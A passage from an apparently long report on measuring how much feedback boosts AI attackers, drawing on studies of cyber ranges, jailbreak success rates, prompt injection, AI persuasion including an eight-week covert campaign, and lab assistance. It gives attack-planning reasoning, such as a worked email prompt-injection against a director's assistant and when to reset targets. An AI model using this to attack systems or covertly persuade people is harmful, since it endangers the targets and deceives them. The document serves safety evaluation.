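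At the lowest level, the agent submitted once and had no testing tools. At the second, it could build the firmware, run it and write tests before its single submission. At the third, it could resubmit for up to an hour, but learnt only whether each version had passed. At the highest level, it could resubmit and saw details of what had failed. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed.

| Model | One submission, no testing tools | One submission, own tests | Resubmission, pass or fail only | Resubmission, full details |
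|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The totals in the last row allow only a rough breakdown of the gain, because the agents did not all resubmit equally often. Going from no tools to full details added 19 passes. Two came with the agents' own tests, nine with the chance to resubmit and a reliable verdict, and eight with details of what had failed. By this count, those details multiplied success by 56/48, or 1.17, among agents that could already retry. The figures for single models are weaker evidence than the totals, because with 15 runs per cell, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 44 to 49 percentage points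 between two cells.

The agents gained almost nothing from their own tests. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that an agent can easily write tests that its faulty program passes, for instance by checking the obvious cases and omitting the case where a sensor stops sending data. An intruder rarely has this problem, because the target's response shows whether the attack worked.

### Longer runs and a hardened network

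The models in these experiments are well behind today's best, and their runs were short. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests of stronger models, released up to November 2025, with much longer runs. AISI and the security company Irregular tested them on private sets of hacking tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. At AISI, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

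A longer run gives the agent both more attempts and more feedback, so these results do not show which of the two matters. AISI illustrates the danger of small budgets with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. But 50 million tokens is enough for 25 separate runs of 2 million. If each run had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some tasks are much harder than others, so testers would have to compare one long run with many short ones that use the same total number of tokens.

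To help with this choice, Irregular has proposed measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget per run is small, because nearly every run ends too early. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can reset the target would do best to stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start again, while one who can't reset it has to keep going.

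AISI also tests agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an intruder must complete a long series of steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. If those are the true rates and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 84% in two attempts on the company network and 83% in five attempts on the industrial system. The same update, from May 2026, includes an estimate by the research group METR that AI's ability in software engineering doubles about every 4.2 months.

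By December, the best models barely needed repeated attempts on a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a well-protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

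*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received a goal and a network connection, but no passwords. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learnt on different systems and built their own tools.

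AISI had not planted a way in, so there was no known route to write down as a list of commands. A fixed sequence would have had to guess the results of those experiments, so its chance of success was presumably close to zero, which would make the adaptivity gap on this range very large. But nobody has measured that chance, and a model that had practised on an identical network could replay its successful route without needing the network's replies.

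The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections were off. Zorz reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The most important difference for an attack that depends on experiments was that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms. With such a team, every failed experiment over those 15 hours would have risked ending the attack.

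### Whether stronger models gain more from feedback

There are good reasons to expect the gap to widen as models improve. A model can use a reply only if it understands it, and Olausson and colleagues found direct evidence of this. When GPT-3.5 repaired its programs using its own comments, it did little or no better than when it wrote new programs. When it used comments from the stronger GPT-4, it did better than with either method. GPT-3.5 made the repairs in both cases, so the gain came from GPT-4's better reading of the errors. GPT-4 also gained more than GPT-3.5 from repairing its own programs on these problems, up to 8%.

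The cyber results are similar. In the tests by AISI and Irregular, newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had levelled off. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so extra rounds did not help them. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did, although all of them could see the results of their actions.

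Feedback may instead add less for a better model, because the model gets more right the first time. On an easier set of programming problems, Olausson and colleagues found that the weak Code Llama gained up to 10% from repair and the stronger GPT-3.5 at most 3%, because GPT-3.5 already solved nearly all of them. Among the models tested on firmware, gpt-5.4 passed 13 of 15 runs without feedback, so feedback could have raised its success rate by a factor of at most 1.15.

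In the firmware results, full feedback and resubmission helped the middle-ranked models most, because the weakest model couldn't use the help and the strongest hardly needed it. From weakest to strongest, the models gained 0, 2, 5, 6, 4, 1 and 1 extra passes. They are ranked by how they did without feedback, with the two that scored zero ranked by size.

A simple calculation shows why this pattern should depend on the length of the task. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and a weak model gets each step right 50% of the time when it plans in advance and 80% of the time when it can see the results so far. For a strong model, suppose the figures are 95% and 99%.

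| | 4 steps, planned in advance | 4 steps, with feedback | 40 steps, planned in advance | 40 steps, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 6% | 41% | about 0% | 0.01% |
| Strong model | 81% | 96% | 13% | 67% |

On the short task, feedback adds 35 percentage points to the weak model's success rate and 15 to the strong model's, so the benefit shrinks as models improve. On the long task, it adds almost nothing for the weak model and 54 points for the strong one. Feedback multiplies the weak model's success rate on the long task by hundreds of millions, a far larger factor than for the strong model. But the weak model still succeeds only once in 7,500 attempts, so it poses little threat to a target that allows only one attempt.

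The data do not support a single answer for all tasks. On a fixed task, the benefit of feedback first grows as models become more capable, then shrinks. But stronger models also become capable of longer tasks, where the benefit is large again. A tester who kept using the high school puzzles would see feedback matter less and less, even while the same models were using it to get through Zero Energy.

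How much the benefit of interaction can shrink as models improve depends on what the feedback contains. The firmware tasks came with a written description of everything the hidden tests would check, so a good enough model could in principle pass them all without seeing any results. An intruder usually has no such description. If the attack needs a random password from a machine the model has not yet opened, a plan written in advance will fail however strong the model is.

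## Persuading people and guiding laboratory work

An intruder can send a computer the same command many times and usually gets an answer within seconds. People and laboratory experiments are slower and less consistent. A person can hear an argument for the first time only once, and a laboratory worker may wait days to find out whether a procedure worked.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

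In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the political opinions of adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the policy again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. The preprint reports 76,977 participants over three studies, while a summary, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357, probably because many people had more than one conversation.

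The table shows how far opinions moved compared with a control group. Its point values are derived from the published differences of 2.94 and 3.60 points.

| Model | 200-word message | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2 points | 10.1 points | 1.41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 1.52 |

A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with newer models moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

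The ratios of 1.41 and 1.52 are not adaptivity gaps, because a conversation also lets the model make more arguments and take more of the person's time. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote about 294 words per message over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words per conversation. If the 2025 conversations were even half as long, they contained almost five times as much text as the single message.

### The same arguments in both formats

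Conversation has had a smaller and less certain advantage over reading in experiments that give both groups the same arguments. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tried to move 838 Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. One group talked to GPT-4o, and another to a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. A third group read the list of arguments given to the model and the human persuaders. Polarization fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

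Participants enjoyed the AI conversations more and felt the AI had addressed their concerns better. Neither predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for what people had learnt and how much they trusted the source.

Walter's experiment could have missed a modest advantage. With about 280 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages reliably detects only differences of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. The advantage of about three points out of 100 in the larger study is probably smaller than that. Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that interaction or tailoring the message to the reader had much more effect than a single generic message.

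In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five arguments about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay. But four people in each group said they were more willing to act. The groups were small, participants rated their own change of mind, and the conversations could last up to 25 minutes, so this is weak evidence that conversation is more persuasive.

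*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a much larger study with a sample of 19,145, found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This doesn't settle the question either, because the advertisements differed in author and content as well as format, and any of these differences could explain why they did worse.

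### More information or better answers

The 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the amount of information from the effect of the ability to respond. In one condition, the AI wrote as much as it liked and answered at once. In another, it had to match the length and speed of human debaters' messages, writing about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Both versions read the participants' replies, and their conversations had almost the same number of turns.

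The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it moved opinions by 4.2 points less, a drop of about 30%. That drop is larger than the advantage conversation had over a written message in 2025, so extra information could account for all of that advantage. However, the slower answers may also have contributed to the drop.

Information seems to play a smaller role in the 2025 data. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points, so a three-point difference would take ten more claims, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. Information would then explain only part of the difference, unless the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 contained far more claims than average. They may have, since one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts.

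Giving models information about the participant made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also details such as age and political party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. However, a model without this information could still learn something about the participant from the replies.

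Researchers could test whether replying to what people write makes an AI more persuasive by showing a second group the AI's messages from other people's conversations, one at a time and at the original pace. Each reader would see messages written for someone who started with the same opinion. Both groups would see the same amount of text over the same time, but only the original participants would have received answers to what they wrote.

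Longer contact does not guarantee a larger effect. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI covertly tried to change people's opinions about universal basic income over eight weeks. A single open conversation about it moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert attempts. The covert AI had many more chances to adapt, but it had to hide its purpose and wait for openings in conversations about other things.

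A chat window does not persuade people by itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which about 22% of people chose a sponsored product from a search page that listed such products first. When a chatbot listed them first without arguing for them, 27% chose one, which was not a significant increase. When the chatbot argued for the products, 61% did. A fixed sales text might also have produced some of this increase.

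People may also resist once they know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. Telling shoppers in advance that it would promote certain products lowered the share from 61% to 56%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

The ratios for opinions may not apply to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that an AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to act.

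### Learning from noisy replies

A persuader sees what the other person writes but not how far their opinion has moved, so the persuader has no checker in the sense used for jailbreaks and break-ins. The other person may agree only out of politeness, or argue to the end and change their mind later.

Even a persuader who could see the ratings would be slow to learn which messages work better. Suppose two messages differ by three points in their average effect, and the change in rating has a standard deviation of 20 points across people. The persuader would need to try each message on about 700 people to tell reliably which is better.

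This may be why practice helped the debaters so little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, and the margin of error (−0.5 to +2.5) includes zero.

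An organisation with enough conversations can average out the noise. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. At nine minutes each, that is almost a year of continuous talk. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and 0.6 points to that of models from leading developers. Most of the learning came from other people's reactions before the conversation began, much as an intruder learns from a practice copy.

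### Beginners with a model at hand

In laboratory work, the person talking to the model also has to carry out its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with work that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

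Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

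Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers monitored 22 stages across all the tasks after the first, and a larger share of the group with models reached each of 21 of them. An unplanned analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

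None of these ratios measures an adaptivity gap, because both groups saw the results of their own experiments and could change what they did next. To find out what interaction with the model adds, the researchers would have needed a third group that worked from a manual the same models had written in advance.

### Where the loop breaks

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that the average participant attended. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that participants who used the models more did better at the only task with enough successes to check.

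But a model could get information about an experiment only from the participant, and 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture. A beginner may overlook the detail that explains a failure, or not realise that it is worth mentioning. If the model is only ever told "it didn't work", it is in the same position as an attacker who is only ever told "not yet", and the adaptivity gap for its advice is 1.

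The beginner also has to judge the advice and carry it out in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a manual skill that is hard to put into words.

These weaknesses compound. Suppose a beginner notices the sign of a fault half the time and tells the model about it in 60% of those cases. The model then gives the right advice 80% of the time, and the beginner follows it correctly half the time. One round therefore corrects the fault with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12%. A model that always gave the right advice would raise this to only 15%.

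The trial included only beginners with four hours of training in using models, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### When the model gets the results directly

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks removed most of the human work by connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run experiments and return the measurements. To lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, analysed the results and designed the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 compositions in six rounds, and that GPT-5 had earlier improved other laboratory protocols in a similar way. According to R&D World, the work took six months.

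*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best. That figure compares the final result with earlier methods, so it does not isolate the effect of feedback. The right control would be a single round in which GPT-5 chose all 36,000 compositions in advance. Testing a well-spread list of that size might have produced much of the same improvement.

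Six rounds in six months is slow compared with a break-in, where an agent may get thousands of replies in a day. But slow feedback matters less when each round returns many results, and GPT-5 had about 6,000 to learn from in each round. In the covering and diagnosis problems that Ghuge and colleagues studied, six or seven rounds worked nearly as well as adapting after every result.

Large rounds also make it easier to tell real differences from noise. Suppose one version of a procedure works 20% of the time and another 40%. A worker needs about 80 tries of each to tell reliably which is better. A beginner who manages two tries a week would take a year and a half. A laboratory that runs 6,000 tests in a round could try 75 versions 80 times each.

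GPT-5 and the beginners are not fully comparable, because GPT-5 started from a method that already worked and had a number to improve, while the beginners had to get their procedures to work at all. Still, the model's own ability matters more when robots do the work. If robots get recording, reporting and carrying out the work each right 95% of the time, the model from the earlier calculation, which gives the right advice 80% of the time, corrects the fault in 69% of rounds. A model that always gave the right advice would correct it in 86%. That improvement adds 17 percentage points with robots, compared with three when a beginner does the work.

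## How to estimate the gap for a particular system

In most experiments so far, the interactive attacker saw the model's replies and also had more tries, a longer transcript or better messages. A team testing its own system can separate these advantages by running the same attacker under four conditions.

### Four conditions on the same targets

Suppose a team wants to know how much feedback helps a model that writes programs to break into servers. The team sets up 100 practice servers, each with a different flaw. In each try, the model writes a program, and the team runs it on a server and then resets the server.

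1. *One-shot query:* the model writes one program for each server.
2. *Repeated sampling:* the model writes 50 programs for each server, each in a new conversation with the same instructions.
3. *Fixed sequence:* the model writes 50 different programs for each server before the team runs any of them.
4. *Adaptive strategy:* the model sees the output of each program before it writes the next, up to 50 programs.

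The team keeps the model version, instructions, tools, servers and test of success the same throughout. The cost still varies, because the adaptive model has to read an ever longer transcript. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting calls to helper models and tools as well as the number of answers from the target. The team could also repeat the comparison at equal cost.

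With repeated sampling, the team should run all 50 programs even if an early one succeeds, because running them all gives a much better estimate of the single-try success rate. Two successes in 100 single tries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

As a further control, the team could show the model outputs from a different server. The transcript would then be about as long as in the adaptive condition but would contain no information about the model's own target. Because false outputs can also mislead the model, the team should use this control in addition to the fixed sequence, not instead of it.

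### Splitting the headline factor

Suppose one try succeeds 2% of the time, 50 independent tries succeed on 63.6% of the servers, and 50 adaptive tries on 90%. Comparing only the first and last figures, the team would conclude that interaction makes the model 45 times as dangerous. But

90/2 = (63.6/2) × (90/63.6), or about 32 × 1.4.

More tries account for a factor of 32, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for feedback. The fixed sequence can reduce the factor attributed to feedback. If the sequence succeeds on 72% of the servers, planning a varied list accounts for a factor of 1.13 and feedback for the remaining 1.25.

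Published comparisons often omit the repeated-sampling condition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study that allowed one jailbreak method 392 answers per goal and another method only one. With 392 independent answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer produces at least one success 98% of the time. In their own test, they sent each unchanged harmful request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about as many tries, according to a different judge.

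The result also depends on the budget. The invented servers might produce these success rates:

| Tries allowed | Repeated sampling | Fixed sequence | Adaptive strategy | Adaptive ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 22% | 45% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 64% | 72% | 90% | 1.25 |
| 200 | 98% | 99% | 93% | 0.94 |

Feedback doubles the success rate at ten tries but appears to lower it at 200. By then the adaptive model has stopped improving, perhaps because it keeps revising a wrong approach on the last seven servers, as some of the coding agents did. The team should raise the budget until each curve levels off, and publish the curves.

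Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on one model reversed when they changed how many answers each attack could use. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 answers, while a fictional-story attack succeeded on 32% with one. When each could use five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, which may explain part of its fall. Zhang and colleagues say that success rates partly measure how much search the attack was allowed.

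A curve can also flatten very early. In tests of frontier models by the research institute AI4I (2026), adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so within the first one or two refinements. A five-message limit on conversations would have stopped few of them.

*Fair ASR* (2026) also reports the average number of calls made to the target, counting the full budget for every goal the attack fails to reach. For repeated sampling on the invented servers, this average is 31.8 calls. But 36% of the servers withstood all 50 tries, and how many more they would have needed is unknown. The median number of tries per server, which is 35 here, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on that unknown number.

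### Why the team has to run the repeated tries

The team might be tempted to calculate the repeated-sampling result from the single-try rate, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is 63.6%. This works only if every server is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the servers fall to 4% of tries and the other half never fall. The average is still 2%, but 50 tries now succeed on

½ × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) = 43.5%

of the servers. A team that relied on the formula would put the factor for feedback at 1.4, when the true ratio of adaptive to repeated tries is 2.1. Nor could further repetition close the difference, because it can never succeed on more than half the servers.

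Published results on prompt injection show how large this error can be. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6), and two of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

| Model and test | One try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
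| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, known attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% | 200 | 100% | 77.5% |

In the last row, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same 9.3% chance of success in every scenario, this would almost certainly have happened in all 40.

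A team that can't run many tries per goal can estimate how much the chance of success varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In one simple version, the average chance of success on a single try is 1/(1 + b), and the chance that n tries all fail is b/(b + n). For Claude Opus 4.5, the single-try rate of 4.7% gives b = 20.3. The curve then predicts 33% for ten tries, almost exactly the measured value, but 83% for 100 tries, which is 20 percentage points too high. Some goals may have been impossible to achieve with any number of tries, and a good fit at ten tries doesn't rule that out. Running the full number of tries on at least some of the goals is therefore worthwhile.

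### Mistakes by the judge add up

The servers show whether a program got in, but a person or a model usually has to judge whether a jailbreak worked. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each. When they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, every request succeeded. The rate fell to 50% when a language model also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, and to about 42% when one of the researchers read the answers informally.

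A judge's mistakes can look like an effect of repetition, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every try. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful adds at most one percentage point to a one-shot success rate. Over 50 tries, it would report a success on 39% of goals even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The judge's errors can also look like an effect of feedback. An adaptive attacker that uses the judge's scores to improve its prompts may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final result. A judge may also make different mistakes on long conversations than on single answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems reports harmful-answer rates of 60% and 46%, although the true rate for both is 50%. The team should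 have people check a sample of answers from every condition.

### When a ratio misleads

Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the fixed plan's 72% limits the ratio of success rates to 1/0.72, or 1.39, even for a perfect adaptive attacker. When both approaches usually succeed, odds show the difference better. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 2.6 for the fixed plan and 9 for the adaptive strategy, a ratio of 3.5. If a better adaptive strategy succeeded on 99% of the servers, the ratio of success rates would rise only from 1.25 to 1.38, but the odds ratio would rise from 3.5 to 38.5. The team should report the success rates as well, because an odds ratio of 38.5 does not mean 38.5 times as many break-ins.

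Query counts are more useful when an attacker can keep trying. If all the servers are equally vulnerable, repeated sampling needs 114 tries to reach the 90% success rate that the adaptive strategy reaches in 50, so feedback saves a little over half the tries. If repeated sampling never works on half the servers, it can't reach 90% in any number of tries, and the team should report that instead of a ratio.

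If the fixed sequence never succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Zero successes on 100 servers are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so an adaptive rate of 90% shows only that the ratio is at least about 30.

### What the measured ratio says about the true gap

The team has probably found neither the best adaptive strategy nor the best fixed sequence, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the measured 1.25. If the best adaptive strategy would have succeeded on 95% of the servers and the best fixed sequence on 85%, the true gap would be 1.12. If those rates were 99% and 75%, it would be 1.32.

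The measured ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, but the result for the fixed sequence does give an upper bound. Let F be its measured success rate and F* that of the best fixed sequence. Since F* is at least F and no adaptive strategy can exceed 100%,

true gap ≤ 1/F* ≤ 1/F.

Apart from sampling error, the gap on these servers with 50 tries is at most 1.39, no matter how skilled future attackers are. With ten tries, where the fixed list succeeds 22% of the time, the bound is 4.5. A team can therefore learn a lot about the gap by improving its fixed list. It should do this on other servers, so that the list isn't tuned using feedback from the test servers.

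A ratio near 1 may mean only that the attacker is bad at using feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that agents in hacking contests typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, and failed to change their approach after errors. The models they tested date from January 2026 or earlier, and the best current models do recover from errors. A team that finds no benefit from feedback should run the same attacker on a task where feedback is known to help, such as the clicking lock. If the attacker gains nothing there either, the team can conclude little about the system from its original result.

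Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe system. To keep the chance of passing a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%, a test must require 299 harmless answers in a row. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it must require about 3,000. Kaur leaves open how far adaptive attacks could reduce these numbers for very rare harms.

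### What to expect before testing

The theory can tell a team roughly what to expect, and so where to spend its effort.

| Question | Points to a small gap | Points to a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures reveal anything beyond the failure? | No, they all look alike | Yes, they help to choose the next step |
| Do later steps depend on earlier results? | No, there are many separate ways in | Yes, each step needs something from the last |
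| How many rounds are possible? | One or very few | At least one for each dependent step |
| Can the attacker reset the target? | Yes, so more tries can replace feedback | No, so a wrong guess may end the attack |

If the attacker has a single goal, the first question can be enough to determine the gap, because the gap is 1 when all failures look alike. An attacker with several goals can also learn from successes.

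Suppose an attacker wants a company director's AI assistant to forward private messages, and hides instructions to do so in an email. If this fails, the attacker hears nothing, so the next email can't build on the last. The attacker can also practise beforehand on a copy of the assistant. The gap during the attack should therefore be 1, and the team should test large numbers of well-prepared emails instead of building an attacker that responds to the assistant.

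The answer changes if the attacker emails 1,000 people who use the same assistant. Anthropic notes that one such email can compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose the attacker has ten versions of the email, only one of which works. A fixed plan compromises 100 assistants on average. An attacker who first sends each version to one person can see which version brings back messages and send it to the other 990 people. This compromises 991 assistants, so two rounds are enough for a gap of almost 10.

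An agent breaking into an unfamiliar company network is a very different case. It can learn what to do next from error messages and files, later steps need passwords from earlier ones, and it can act hundreds of times a day. The network also does not reset. If the attack has eight steps and the agent has a 60% chance of guessing each one in advance, a fixed plan works 1.7% of the time. Feedback could therefore multiply the success rate by up to 60.

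Detection reduces the gap. If the agent needs 30 actions to complete the attack, and each has a 2% chance of ending it through detection, the agent succeeds at most 55% of the time. The fixed plan of eight actions succeeds 1.4% of the time, so the ratio between them is at most 38. The team should run this test with the company's usual monitoring switched on, and count alarms as well as successes.

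### How current reporting compares

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) lists six things a safety test has to specify: the forbidden behaviour, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and when to stop, the judge, the burden on honest users, and the exact version and settings of the system. The four conditions cover most of these but not the burden on honest users. A system that refuses every request will show no danger and no gap, so the team should also test the system on harmless tasks.

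Anthropic publishes much of the data this procedure requires. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a set of known attacks. For attackers that learn from the model's responses, it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic also says it deliberately made its test easier for attackers than real conditions, where they usually don't know the exact target and risk detection with each attempt.

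These figures still don't show how much feedback helps, because the known attacks and the adaptive ones use different scenarios and budgets. Also, in the coding test, the security company Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier models and then ran it unchanged on the new one, so it did much of its learning before the test. Running a list of prewritten attacks on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario, would provide the missing comparison.

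A success rate also depends on the particular attack, not only the model. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the coding attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against the model. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives 2.68% for Opus 5, possibly because the attacker had improved. Both tests used 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each.

The model can change too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a test measures a frozen version of the model, so its results would go out of date if the model kept learning from its users. A team would then have to repeat the measurement periodically.

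### From success rate to harm

A higher success rate on practice servers does not translate directly into damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. In the simplest version,

expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

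Suppose 200 attackers each make five attempts a year. An attacker who gets into a server steals money 10% of the time, and each theft costs $100,000. If attackers using the model get in 72% of the time with a fixed list and 90% with feedback, the expected harm is $7.2 million a year with the list and $9 million with feedback, a ratio of 1.25.

But some of this harm would have happened without AI. If the same attackers would get in 40% of the time using other tools, they would do $4 million of harm anyway. The model then adds $3.2 million with a fixed list and $5 million with feedback, or 1.56 times as much. One-shot queries add nothing, because attackers who get in 2% of the time with the model would do better without it.

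The number of attackers may matter more than the gap. If an agent that handles errors by itself leads another 200 people to attack who otherwise would not have, the total rises to $18 million and the added harm to $14 million. No experiment on practice servers can show whether this will happen.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how test results change each factor, then uses simulation to combine the uncertainty in those estimates into a range for the total risk. The estimates can easily be less certain than the measured gap, because practice servers may be easier to break into than real ones, defenders may respond to a wave of attacks, and a few very damaging break-ins may account for most of the harm.

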